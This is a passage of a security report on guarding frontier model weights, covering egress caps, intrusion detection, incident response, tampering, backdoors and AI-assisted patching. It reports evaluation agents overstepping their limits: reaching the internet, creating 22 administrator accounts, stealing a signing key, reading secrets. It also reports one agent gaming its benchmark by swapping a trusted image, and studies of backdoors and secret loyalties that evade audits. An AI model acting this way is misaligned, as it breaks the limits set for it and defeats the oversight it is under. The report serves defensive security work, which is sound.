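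The safest replacement is a read-only package store like the one Keirstead proposed. If some jobs need live web pages, the service that fetches them should refuse uploads, give each job its own login and limit how much each job can send. An intruder can send data out even in a page request, by putting it in the address. OpenAI now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and allows them only a cached service for specific tasks. Other research jobs can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval.

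### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic introduced egress caps before the July incidents. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls, most of which follow established practice. Anthropic wanted to get the caps low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised many of its systems. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. To set the caps, staff also had to find out what data was leaving and why, which improved detection.

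The August 2026 risk report still lists egress limits among ten controls on weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic says its clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and that it has retired some shared internal services. Anthropic has not published the outbound data rate it allows, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal the weights.

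### Where caps fit badly

Caps on outgoing data work best on clusters that have little reason to send any, but inference servers have to send answers to users. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that if a service sends about 1 TB of answers a day, an attacker who controls its servers could hide a 1 TB model in those answers in about a day. The service's normal traffic averages 93 megabits per second, so a cap of 10 megabits per second would block almost nine-tenths of it.

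One proposed defense is to check the model's answers on a separate, isolated server. A language model picks its words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, so the checking server can work out which words an honest server would probably have produced. Unlikely words may contain hidden data. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this check left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic usable for theft and increased the time needed to steal the weights from one day to more than 200. The checking server also needs the weights, so the lab has another copy to guard. If the thief could also compress the model to one-sixteenth of its size, the 200 days would become less than two weeks.

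*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explores a way to tighten the cap without turning customers away. The model rewrites its answer concisely, software compresses the result, and a smaller model outside the boundary helps unpack it. This reduces the answer to about 3 percent of its original size. A service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day could then need only about 30, and at that cap an uncompressed terabyte would take about a month to leave. But customers would get a shortened answer, and the lab would pay for the extra computing.

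The kind of output a service sends also affects how quickly weights can be stolen. A thief who hides weights in answers can collect only what the service sends to accounts they control. Suppose 10 million users each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, and the thief controls 1 percent of the accounts. The thief can collect at most 3 gigabytes a day, so stealing a terabyte takes at least 11 months. If each user also receives one 1-megabyte image a day, the minimum falls to just under ten days. A lab that uses a separate model to generate images should therefore run that model on servers that don't hold the language model's weights.

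A cap also works poorly for copying between sites, because a legitimate transfer of weights to a new datacentre looks much like a theft. It works even worse for reinforcement learning across two sites, where sending a terabyte of new weights every hour takes 2.2 gigabits per second, more than 200 times the lower cap in the first example. On such a link, the lab has to rely on encryption and on fixed endpoints, so that the weights can go only to its own machines.

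Thiergart and colleagues rule out direct network connections between Weight Enclaves at different sites, and data too large to send under the cap has to be carried on encrypted drives. They concede that this might make training across sites infeasible, and speculate that a lab could carry training updates between sites once a day. Most labs would find it simpler to keep each training run at one site.

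### Detecting an intruder who has root

An intruder with root can silence a server's security sensors as well as its logs, so a lab needs records that the compromised machine doesn't control:

- Network records, from switches and gateways, show how much each machine sent and where.
- Identity records show who requested or used a login, and from which machine.
- Control-plane records list commands to the cluster manager and the cloud provider, such as creating an administrator or opening a public address.

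These records should go immediately to storage run by separate administrators, where the cluster's staff can add entries but not change or delete them. An alarm should also go off when a sensor stops reporting, since a crashed sensor looks the same from outside as one an intruder has disabled.

The identity records proved useful on 19 July, when OpenAI's first alert of the day concerned unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory. The alert came almost four hours before agents gained root on the worker node. An intruder who forges logins with a stolen signing key can avoid the log of issued logins, but the forged logins still appear in the log of logins in use. A login that appears only in the log of logins in use is therefore probably forged.

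Partial monitoring leaves large gaps. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all involved one category of traffic, and that the company's monitor examined only 0.2 percent of it. If that sample is random, an intruder could take about 350 suspicious actions before the monitor had an even chance of examining one. A lab can more easily keep complete records of traffic volumes, because those records are far smaller than the traffic itself.

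Decoy credentials look like real passwords or keys, but using one triggers an alarm. They are cheap, and they produce few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. Anthropic listed decoy systems among its defences in 2025, and OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind after the July intrusion. If ten of the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read had been decoys, an intruder who tried 100 of the 956 at random would have had a 67 percent chance of triggering an alarm. An alarm triggered by reading a decoy, not just by using it, would have gone off sooner.

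Alarms on outgoing data volume should cover several periods. Suppose a lab sets an alarm at 50 gigabytes a day. A thief who sends 49 gigabytes a day never triggers it and can take a one-terabyte weights file in three weeks. A second alarm, set at 200 gigabytes in any seven days, would go off on the fifth day, when less than a quarter of the file was gone.

### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI's systems raised alerts three times before the company contained the intrusion. OpenAI's summary says that in late May an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how significant that was.

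On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network for open services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. Because a hacking test is expected to set off alarms, staff can easily accept "it's the evaluation" as an explanation. They needed a rule, agreed before the test, about which systems the agents could touch.

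The second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found an unauthorised administrator and plugins that could run commands, and took the service offline that day. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July with a rebuilt copy of Artifactory that could still connect to the internet. Agents were using that connection the next day.

The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later. The table shows how much data could leave the cluster in the time OpenAI took to respond, at the two speeds used earlier.

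| Period | Time | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of OpenAI's new 30-minute targets, one after the other | 1 hour | 450 GB | 4.5 GB |
| From the 19 July alert to the first stopped evaluations | 5 hours 34 minutes | 2.5 TB | 25 GB |
| From renewed internet access on 8 July to the same point | 11.7 days | 127 TB | 1.27 TB |

At the higher speed, a thief could have sent two terabytes between the alert and the response. The lower speed would have protected most of the model during those hours, but not over the 11.7 days when nobody noticed the new route.

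OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when the systems that monitor its models' written reasoning and actions flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody thought it needed to stop.

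A pause within an hour of the 19 July alert would have come well before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. But a conventional security tool raised that alert, and OpenAI has published no such deadline for alerts from those tools. The deadlines it has published are also only goals, with no published record of how often staff meet them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

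An hour is still a long time against an automated intruder. OpenAI is building a system that ends evaluations if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. For some evaluations, Anthropic already has a system that automatically blocks an apparent escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that serious alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

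OpenAI also restarted more slowly than it had in early July. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed these jobs one at a time. In late August, some were still waiting to move to environments that met the new requirements.

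### The order of response

A lab that suspects an intruder is near its weights should usually act in this order:

1. Cut egress at the gateway. This takes one action, limits the loss immediately and leaves evidence on the machines intact. The lab should also freeze cloud network settings, so that the intruder can't open another route. Customer-facing servers need a switch of their own, or staff will hesitate to cut off research clusters for fear of taking the product down.
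2. Stop the workloads the intruder may control, and save copies of their disks and memory first if that takes only minutes. If the signs point to sabotage, this step comes before cutting egress, because a saboteur doesn't need a way out.
3. Revoke every credential that the compromised machines could read, including those nobody has seen the intruder use. Staff should do this from a clean machine and look for accounts the intruder has added. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.
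4. Rebuild the affected nodes from clean images, and check shared storage for anything left behind, such as the key material that OpenAI's agents reused on 19 July. The rebuilt system also needs a different design if the old one gave the intruder a way in.
5. Rotate signing and encryption keys once the machines that will hold them are clean. An intruder who has a signing key can issue new logins as fast as the lab revokes old ones, so any service that trusts the key should stay offline until the lab replaces it.
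6. Establish whether the weights left. Staff should protect the relevant records from the start, but the full answer usually takes longer than the other steps.

OpenAI did much of this in July, but in a different order. It began stopping evaluations on 19 July and made its main cuts to outbound access the next day.

To find out whether the weights left the cluster, investigators can compare the storage logs, which show who read each checkpoint, with the key service's log and the network records. Sometimes the total outbound volume is enough to rule out theft of a full copy. A 1 TB model takes up 62.5 gigabytes when compressed 16-fold and 10 gigabytes when compressed 100-fold. If complete records show that only 5 gigabytes left during the whole intrusion, the intruder can't have taken a full copy, even at 100-fold compression. If 40 gigabytes left, the intruder could have taken a copy compressed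 100-fold but not one compressed 16-fold.

A lab may not discover a theft for months, so it has to keep its network records at least that long. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. The company did not find a January incident until August. A lab that deletes its network records after 90 days could not investigate a theft it discovered that late. If the records are missing or the intruder could have altered them, the lab should assume that someone else has the weights.

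## Guarding weights and training runs against tampering

Limits on outbound traffic don't stop an intruder who wants to damage a model instead of copying it. Root access on one machine may be enough if that machine can write to the relevant files. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes attacks that make a model worse from attacks that plant behaviour to serve the attacker. An intruder can also destroy the files.

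| Target | Destruction | Quiet loss of quality | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored checkpoints | Delete them or their encryption keys | Add small errors to the weights | Substitute a model trained elsewhere |
| Training data | Delete it | Remove or mislabel good examples | Add poisoned examples |
| Training code | Delete it | Introduce a subtle bug | Make the code add its own examples |
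| Evaluation results | Delete them | Lower a good checkpoint's scores so that staff discard it | Hide a failed safety test |
| Running jobs | Stop them | Slow or corrupt the calculation | Change the weights in memory |

A lab quickly notices when an intruder destroys model weights and can restore them from other copies, unless the intruder also deletes the keys needed to decrypt those copies.

Crude attempts to lower a model's quality are also easy to spot. Banerjee and Aarne point out that random changes to the weights cause a sudden jump in loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A subtle bug is harder to detect because it may leave the model only slightly worse than it would have been, and the lab has no undamaged version for comparison. Banerjee notes elsewhere that the most successful sabotage may never become known.

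A backdoor is hidden behaviour, such as inserting security flaws into one organisation's code, that appears only in response to a trigger and can leave ordinary performance intact. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of poisoned text, an outsider would have to plant about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.0003 percent of a 100-trillion-token training set. An intruder who can write to the data after filtering needs only the 250 documents.

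### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A lab can record the hash when it saves a checkpoint and check it whenever a machine loads the file. At 2 GB per second, hashing Kimi K3's 1.56 TB takes 13 minutes, or less if several machines share the work.

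An intruder who can replace a checkpoint can often replace a hash stored beside it. To solve this problem, a separate service signs the hash with a private key, and any machine with the matching public key can check the signature. The OpenSSF Model Signing tool does this for models of any format or size.

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, not that the file was sound at the time. If an intruder poisons the training data and the lab signs the resulting checkpoint, the signature will still be valid. Google (2023) acknowledged this limit when it promoted model signing and paired signatures with SLSA, a specification that adds information about how a file was built.

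Signatures are therefore most useful after training, as the checkpoint moves between storage, evaluation and inference servers. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend periodically checking the weights a server is actually using, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without such a channel, an intruder with root could report the correct hash while serving different weights.

### The poisoned image cache

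Container images need the same protection because they supply the code that jobs run. Engineers often request an image by its tag, a readable name that points to particular contents. Anyone who can point the tag at a different image can change the code that the job runs.

During the July intrusion, an agent used a flaw, CVE-2026-66384, to replace a trusted image in OpenAI's copy of Artifactory with its own content under the same name. The image was for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the replacement was meant to run on the machine the agent was supposed to attack, so that the agent could pass its test. A new or restarted target could have run the image automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any job downloaded or ran it, but its account doesn't identify a control that would have prevented a job from doing so.

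A lab can close this route by requesting images by hash instead of by tag, so that the machine refuses any other content. It can also require images to be signed with its own key. Either check proves that a job is running the image the lab approved. The lab must store the signing key outside the package service. Agents stole Artifactory's login-signing key four days later, and they could also have taken an image-signing key stored on the same service.

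Approval of images and training code is only as reliable as the review behind it. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), researchers hid a backdoor in a model's supporting scripts to steal a victim's training data. The training loss stayed close to normal, and static-analysis tools raised no alerts. Twenty audits by Gemini 3 Pro and ten by GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to identify the backdoor. The attack did slow training by 13.8 percent, which a lab that tracks the time per step might notice. It was designed to steal data, but saboteurs could hide code in the same place.

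### Logs, write permissions and offline copies

A lab can record its checkpoints in an append-only log kept by separate administrators, as its network records are. Each entry can hold the hashes of the current and previous checkpoints, the versions of the code and data, and the random seed. The log proves what machines reported and in what order. A compromised machine can still add a false entry, but it can't rewrite the entries from before the intrusion.

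Banerjee and Aarne would ideally store the full state at every training step, but they expect storage to be a bottleneck. At 45 TB per save, a run of 100,000 steps would need 4.5 million TB. Hashes take up almost no space, so a lab can log one for every checkpoint and keep only some of the checkpoints.

Giving each job only the write permissions it needs limits the damage an intruder can do from one machine. A training job needs to create new checkpoints, but not to overwrite old ones or edit the data. An evaluation job needs only to read weights and record scores. Write-once storage can protect saved checkpoints, so an intruder with root on a training node could spoil the next checkpoint but not earlier ones. For datasets, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change. These controls don't verify that the checkpoints or data were sound when they were saved.

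Offline copies protect against an intruder who takes over the storage system itself. The lab should encrypt them, keep them at another site, back up the keys separately, and practise restoring a copy. An offline copy only gives the lab an older version for comparison, and if the checkpoint was poisoned before it was copied, the copy is poisoned too.

### Re-running parts of the training

During training, the weights change at every step, so a lab has no fixed hash to check them against. It can instead load a saved checkpoint on clean machines, repeat the next steps with the recorded data and code, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. A match proves that the recorded inputs produced the recorded weights. The comparison doesn't detect poisoned data or malicious code among those inputs, because the re-run reproduces their effects too.

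Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and an intruder tampered with the weights in ten of them. Re-running 50 intervals at random has a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. Re-running 300 raises the chance to 97 percent but takes 30 percent of the compute used for the original training. If the intruder altered only one interval, 50 re-runs have just a 5 percent chance of finding it. Re-running intervals from periods when someone had suspicious access is usually better than choosing them at random.

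A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because training isn't normally exactly repeatable. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on making it so. Some chips also give wrong results without reporting an error. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's fleet have this fault. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a similar rate for machines at Meta, and reports that such an error can be expected every one to two weeks in a large training run. A lab should therefore repeat a mismatched interval on different hardware and test the original machines before it blames an intruder.

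### Corrupting GPU memory

Someone without root access can sometimes alter another tenant's weights through Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which rapidly accessing some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring ones. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, and used four of them to attack five image-recognition models.

Two of the four flips hit the bit with the most effect on a weight's size. Each cut the models' average accuracy from 71 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The other two hit less important bits and reduced it by only 0.02 percentage points. These were the worst results from 50 attempts per model. But with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to reduce the models' accuracy by more than 99 percent on average. Damage this severe is easy to notice on an inference server, and reloading the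 weights from storage repairs it. During training, the damage could carry over into later checkpoints.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. It stopped the 2025 attack but slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack that has since defeated ECC. With ECC off, this attack produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the earlier work.

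With ECC on, their A6000 suffered about one error an hour that ECC could detect but not correct, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. Occasionally, three flips together got past ECC undetected. The researchers used both kinds of error to gain root on the host, in one case even with the IOMMU on. Those exploits caused crashes and gave root access, so the 2025 figures are still the better guide to how bit flips affect a model's accuracy.

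Neither attack has worked on the HBM cards tested so far, the A100 in 2025 and the A30 in 2026. The H100 uses a newer version of HBM, and those results don't prove that it is immune. According to OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, NVIDIA's August guidance is to combine ECC with IOMMU isolation, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and not treat ECC as a complete defence. The Next Web reported that the exploit code was due for release on 15 November.

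An attacker can use Rowhammer to alter a victim's weights only by running code on the same GPU. Labs that keep untrusted jobs off the servers that hold weights therefore avoid most of this risk. An intruder with root access can alter the weights without Rowhammer.

### Looking for planted behaviour

If a lab finds that an intruder had write access, questioning the model is an unreliable way to check for a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only when users held views that would benefit that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of suitable test conversations. Five standard questioning techniques never found it unless the auditor knew the politician's identity, and even then the best detection rate was 17 percent.

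Easier tests can give false confidence. *AuditBench* (2026) found that models with planted behaviours often admitted them when asked directly, until researchers trained the models not to.

Audits also raise false alarms. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an AI auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on a backdoored model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean one. Asking the auditor to name the trigger worked much better. It named the right trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. The test covered only one model of each kind, so the method is promising but unproven.

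Checking the training data is more effective against simple poisoning. Lamerton and Roger found that an AI monitor could identify poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. But *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned data that survives such checks. According to Banerjee and Aarne, an AI judge failed to filter it out even when told exactly how the attack worked.

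Looking inside a model can help detect tampering, especially if the lab has a clean version for comparison. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) found faint internal traces of backdoors that tests of the models' output had missed. In one model, however, the measurement was within the normal range for clean models, so only a comparison with a clean version of the same model could have exposed the attack.

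Further training may not remove a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which backdoors survived safety training, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists removal as an open question. If a lab has good reason to suspect planted behaviour, it should go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering.

### Choosing a clean checkpoint

Suppose a lab saves a checkpoint every five days during a training run. On day 60, staff find a poisoned file in the training data, and the storage log shows that someone added it on day 41. The intruder used an engineer's credential stolen by a malicious package that had arrived on day 27. All the checkpoints have valid signatures and normal test scores, so the lab can't use either to choose between them.

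| Checkpoint | What the lab knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Day 25 | Saved before the malicious package arrived | Use, after checks |
| Days 30, 35 and 40 | Saved while the intruder may have had access, but before the known change | Use only if a re-run reproduces them |
| Days 45, 50, 55 and 60 | Saved after the poisoned file entered the data | Reject |

The safe choice is the day 25 checkpoint, because the intruder could have made changes at any time from day 27. The day 40 checkpoint predates the change that staff found on day 41, but it may contain earlier ones they missed. Before using the day 25 checkpoint, the lab should compare its hash with the log and the offline copy, review the code and data from that date, and re-run training from day 20 to day 25. It also has to remove the poisoned file and the malicious package, or they will damage the new run too.

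Going back to day 25 means repeating 35 days of training. If training is exactly repeatable, the lab may be able to save time by re-running the three intervals between days 25 and 40 simultaneously on three clean clusters, using code and data it approved before day 27. If all three results match the saved checkpoints, the lab can resume from day 40. The checks take five days and the remaining training takes 20, so the lab catches up in 25 days instead of 35. This doesn't save any computing, because re-running an interval takes as much as training it.

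If investigators later find that the intruder arrived on day 18, the lab will have to go back to the checkpoint from day 15, which it can do only if it kept its older checkpoints. Keeping all 12 from the run takes about 540 TB, at 45 TB each. If the lab kept only the latest three, all of them would be poisoned. The lab should also suspect any model it built from a rejected checkpoint or trained on text that a rejected checkpoint generated.

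## Using the same models for defence

A lab can run capable models against its own systems and fix the flaws they find before an intruder exploits them. AI agents now do most of the searching, but in 2026 fixes lagged far behind discoveries, mainly because people still have to review and install the fixes.

| Step | What AI agents can do | What waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Search code and configuration | Read code and access rules, build testing tools | Choosing what to search |
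| Confirm findings | Reproduce a flaw in an isolated virtual machine | Judging whether it matters |
| Write and test patches | Draft a fix, then attack the fixed version | Reviewing and accepting it |
| Deploy | Build packages, restart nodes in batches | Approving downtime |
| Keep testing the boundaries | Attack a copy of the cluster after each change | Limiting the agents, acting on the results |

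### Searching and confirming

A lab should start by searching the code it wrote itself, such as its job launcher, storage gateway and key service, because outside researchers don't search that code. Configuration matters just as much. A provisioning error exposed Hugging Face's clusters, for example. An agent can read all of a lab's access rules and list every account and job that could reach a frontier checkpoint, directly or indirectly.

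Companies that have searched their own products have found many bugs. The blog post *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?* reports that Cloudflare found 2,000, 400 of them serious, and that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, compared with about 25 in Firefox 148.

AI also makes testing tools faster to build. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which engineers from Trail of Bits help open-source projects. The engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a fuzzing lab in less than a day, and they estimate that doing so by hand would have taken several weeks. The lab feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Another of their tools takes publicly known flaws and looks for similar ones in other code.

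Searching each code change as developers make it can catch a flaw before attackers have much time to find it. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Chrome's developers fixed three of them within days of introducing them.

Agents can confirm many findings too, as they did in OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel. But a flaw that an agent can reproduce may still not be a security problem. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of the networking software curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports on the software from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which open-source projects can opt into. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine.

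Only about a quarter of the reports that curl assessed were therefore vulnerabilities, although Anthropic puts its overall rate of true findings at 94.2 percent. Part of the difference may be that attackers can't exploit every real bug. In Patch the Planet, by contrast, Trail of Bits engineers check every finding against the project's own documentation, remove duplicates and reassess the severity before a maintainer sees it.

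A lab has an easier job because it decides what counts as a breach. It can put a decoy checkpoint in a test copy of the cluster and prioritise any flaw that lets an agent reach the decoy.

### Project Glasswing's findings and fixes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Under the project, selected organisations used Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic itself scanned open-source software. The two searches have separate totals, which are easy to confuse.

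By 22 May, Anthropic's open-source scan had produced 23,019 candidate flaws. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14 percent). The dashboard that Openwall (2026) quotes, which covers flaws of every severity, showed 1,596 disclosed across 281 projects and 97 patched (6 percent).

Six weeks was too short to judge the programme. Anthropic follows the research convention of keeping a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears. Several maintainers had also asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

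Time is a weaker explanation for the later figures, which VulnCheck took from Anthropic's public ledger:

| | May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Recorded as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, as a share of findings | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in eight weeks and recorded only 15 more fixes. Over the same period, findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670. Anthropic had withdrawn 419 findings by November.

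The ledger undercounts fixes. VulnCheck has traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger lists as fixed. Even if developers have fixed all 442, that is only 1.2 percent of the findings. Many of the others may never have reached a maintainer, and VulnCheck thinks an error in the ledger inflates the number marked as disclosed. It is therefore difficult to work out how often a report leads to a fix.

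The partners' totals are much larger. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July. Its own open-source scanning added 5,500 verified flaws by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high-severity or critical. Anthropic based the count on a survey of some of the partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The totals don't show how many flaws were fixed. Partners can repair their own software without waiting for an outside maintainer, so they may well have fixed a larger share.

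### What became of OpenAI's patches

Patch the Planet puts more human effort into each finding. By 22 June, Trail of Bits had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of issues and merged dozens of patches, with many issues still in private disclosure. "Dozens" out of "hundreds" could be anywhere from about 3 percent to half, so these figures don't show whether it does better than Glasswing.

OpenAI's October pipeline drafted a patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws it exploited. OpenAI says it "generated patches", and Leong describes them as candidates for people to review. Leong also writes that the system "found and fixed" the flaws, which overstates the result, as does the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. A server stays exposed until kernel developers accept a fix, a distribution ships it and the server's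 owner installs it.

OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly, but its summary gives only the number of patches generated, not how many were merged. OpenAI had both a working exploit and a draft patch for the 649 flaws that were not yet under public discussion when the study ended.

The quality of AI-written patches is uneven. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, tried a simple prompt that returned 60 problems with a fix for each. He told The Register, in an interview reposted by skybrian, that about a third were wrong. The Hacker News cites a finding that roughly 44 percent of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk, though that covers new code as well as patches.

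### What maintainers say about the workload

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports on the kernel's security list, described the change in a message quoted by Willison (2026). Two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. In 2025 it received about ten a week, and the increase was all worthless AI output. By April 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The team had also begun to receive daily duplicates, where different people reported the same bug.

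A month later, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. He blamed duplicate reports from people finding the same bugs with the same tools, which left developers spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that a fix already existed. Netdev's *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a conference talk outline, describes the networking developers as the worst affected.

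The volume of patches alone should not overwhelm the kernel's developers. The slides for Kroah-Hartman's *Linux in the land of LLMs* list 5,221 developers and 78,209 accepted changes in 2025, about nine an hour. At that rate, the kernel takes in 948 patches in less than five days. But only a few people know any one part of the kernel well enough to review a security fix, and reviewing a plausible but wrong patch still uses up their time.

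Some kernel reviewers are cutting back. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, will generally stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated work has grown to half of what he sees in review. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* also attributes a reviewer's departure to poor AI patches.

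Kroah-Hartman is less worried about the kernel as a whole. "For the kernel, we can handle it," he told The Register, but he said other open-source projects need help. Labs depend on many of those smaller projects. A lab that finds a flaw in one of them should send a tested patch with its report and could also pay for reviewers.

### Testing and deploying a patch

A patch can block one exploit and leave the flaw in place, as NVIDIA's first fix for its Container Toolkit did, so running the original exploit against the patched code is not a sufficient test. A lab can also have another agent try to break into the patched version, then run the ordinary tests and a short GPU job to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

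People still need to review the patches that pass automatic tests. If 20 of 60 draft patches are wrong, as in Kroah-Hartman's trial, and the tests reject 15 of those and none of the good ones, five of the remaining 45 are wrong. A wrong patch to the key service or the storage gateway could open a new route to the weights.

A lab can deploy changes to its own code and configuration within hours. It can also install a kernel patch before the maintainers accept it, but must then maintain its own version of the kernel until they do. Other updates depend on suppliers, and these updates are arriving in much larger numbers. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and a record 974 in September, according to Slashdot's November article. Even if an agent writes a patch quickly, restarting a large fleet is still slow.

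### Testing whether the boundaries hold

Finding flaws one at a time doesn't show whether an intruder could combine them, so a lab should also test whole attack routes. It can give an agent the same access as an ordinary job in a copy of the cluster and ask it to reach a decoy checkpoint, alter it, or send a large file out. Separate runs can start from a researcher's stolen login, or from root on one node to test which boundaries still hold after the kernel fails.

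These tests should follow every significant change. A two-day supervised test of OpenAI's rebuilt package service, run in a copy with no real internet connection, might have found the way out before OpenAI's agents used it in July.

One unsuccessful attack is weak evidence that no route exists, because agents' results vary from run to run. If a route does exist and each run has a 30 percent chance of finding it (an invented figure), ten independent runs have a 97 percent chance of finding it at least once. Runs of the same model are not fully independent, though, because they can share blind spots. A lab can check for these by planting a few known weaknesses in the copy and counting how many the agents find.

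### Does finding flaws use up the supply?

If a codebase has a limited number of flaws and developers fix them faster than they add new ones, searches should eventually find fewer. In November, Torvalds saw a hint of this in BPF, which runs small sandboxed programs inside the kernel. A lead developer had told him that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought that most other areas had not reached that point.

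OpenAI's results for the whole kernel suggest the opposite. It reported 24 root exploits in June, and its July and October runs found many more. The searches used different models and budgets, but the earlier ones had clearly missed many exploits.

Comparing two searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 948 flaws, a second finds 600, and 300 appear in both. (Only the 948 is a real figure.) The second search found 300 of the first search's 948, or 31.6 percent. If it also found 31.6 percent of all the flaws, the total is 600 ÷ 0.316, or about 1,900. Together the searches found 1,248 different flaws, so about 650 would remain undiscovered.

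The method assumes that finding a flaw in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Two models with similar training will probably notice the same obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones. Their results then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. The invented kernel below produces the same search results but has 2,940 flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Total | First search | Second search | Both |
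|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both models | 600 | 480 | 300 | 240 |
| Hard for both models | 2,340 | 468 | 300 | 60 |
| All | 2,940 | 948 | 600 | 300 |

If this kernel also contained 1,000 flaws that neither model could recognise, the search results would be the same, but about 1,700 flaws would remain instead of the estimated 650. The estimate can also be too high, for example if the searches concentrate on different parts of the code and so rarely overlap.

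The duplicates that Tarreau, Torvalds and VulnCheck describe may occur because undiscovered flaws are running low or because everyone is using similar tools. Searching by a different method, such as fuzzing or expert review, would help show which explanation is right. If that search also finds mostly known flaws, the number left to discover is probably shrinking.

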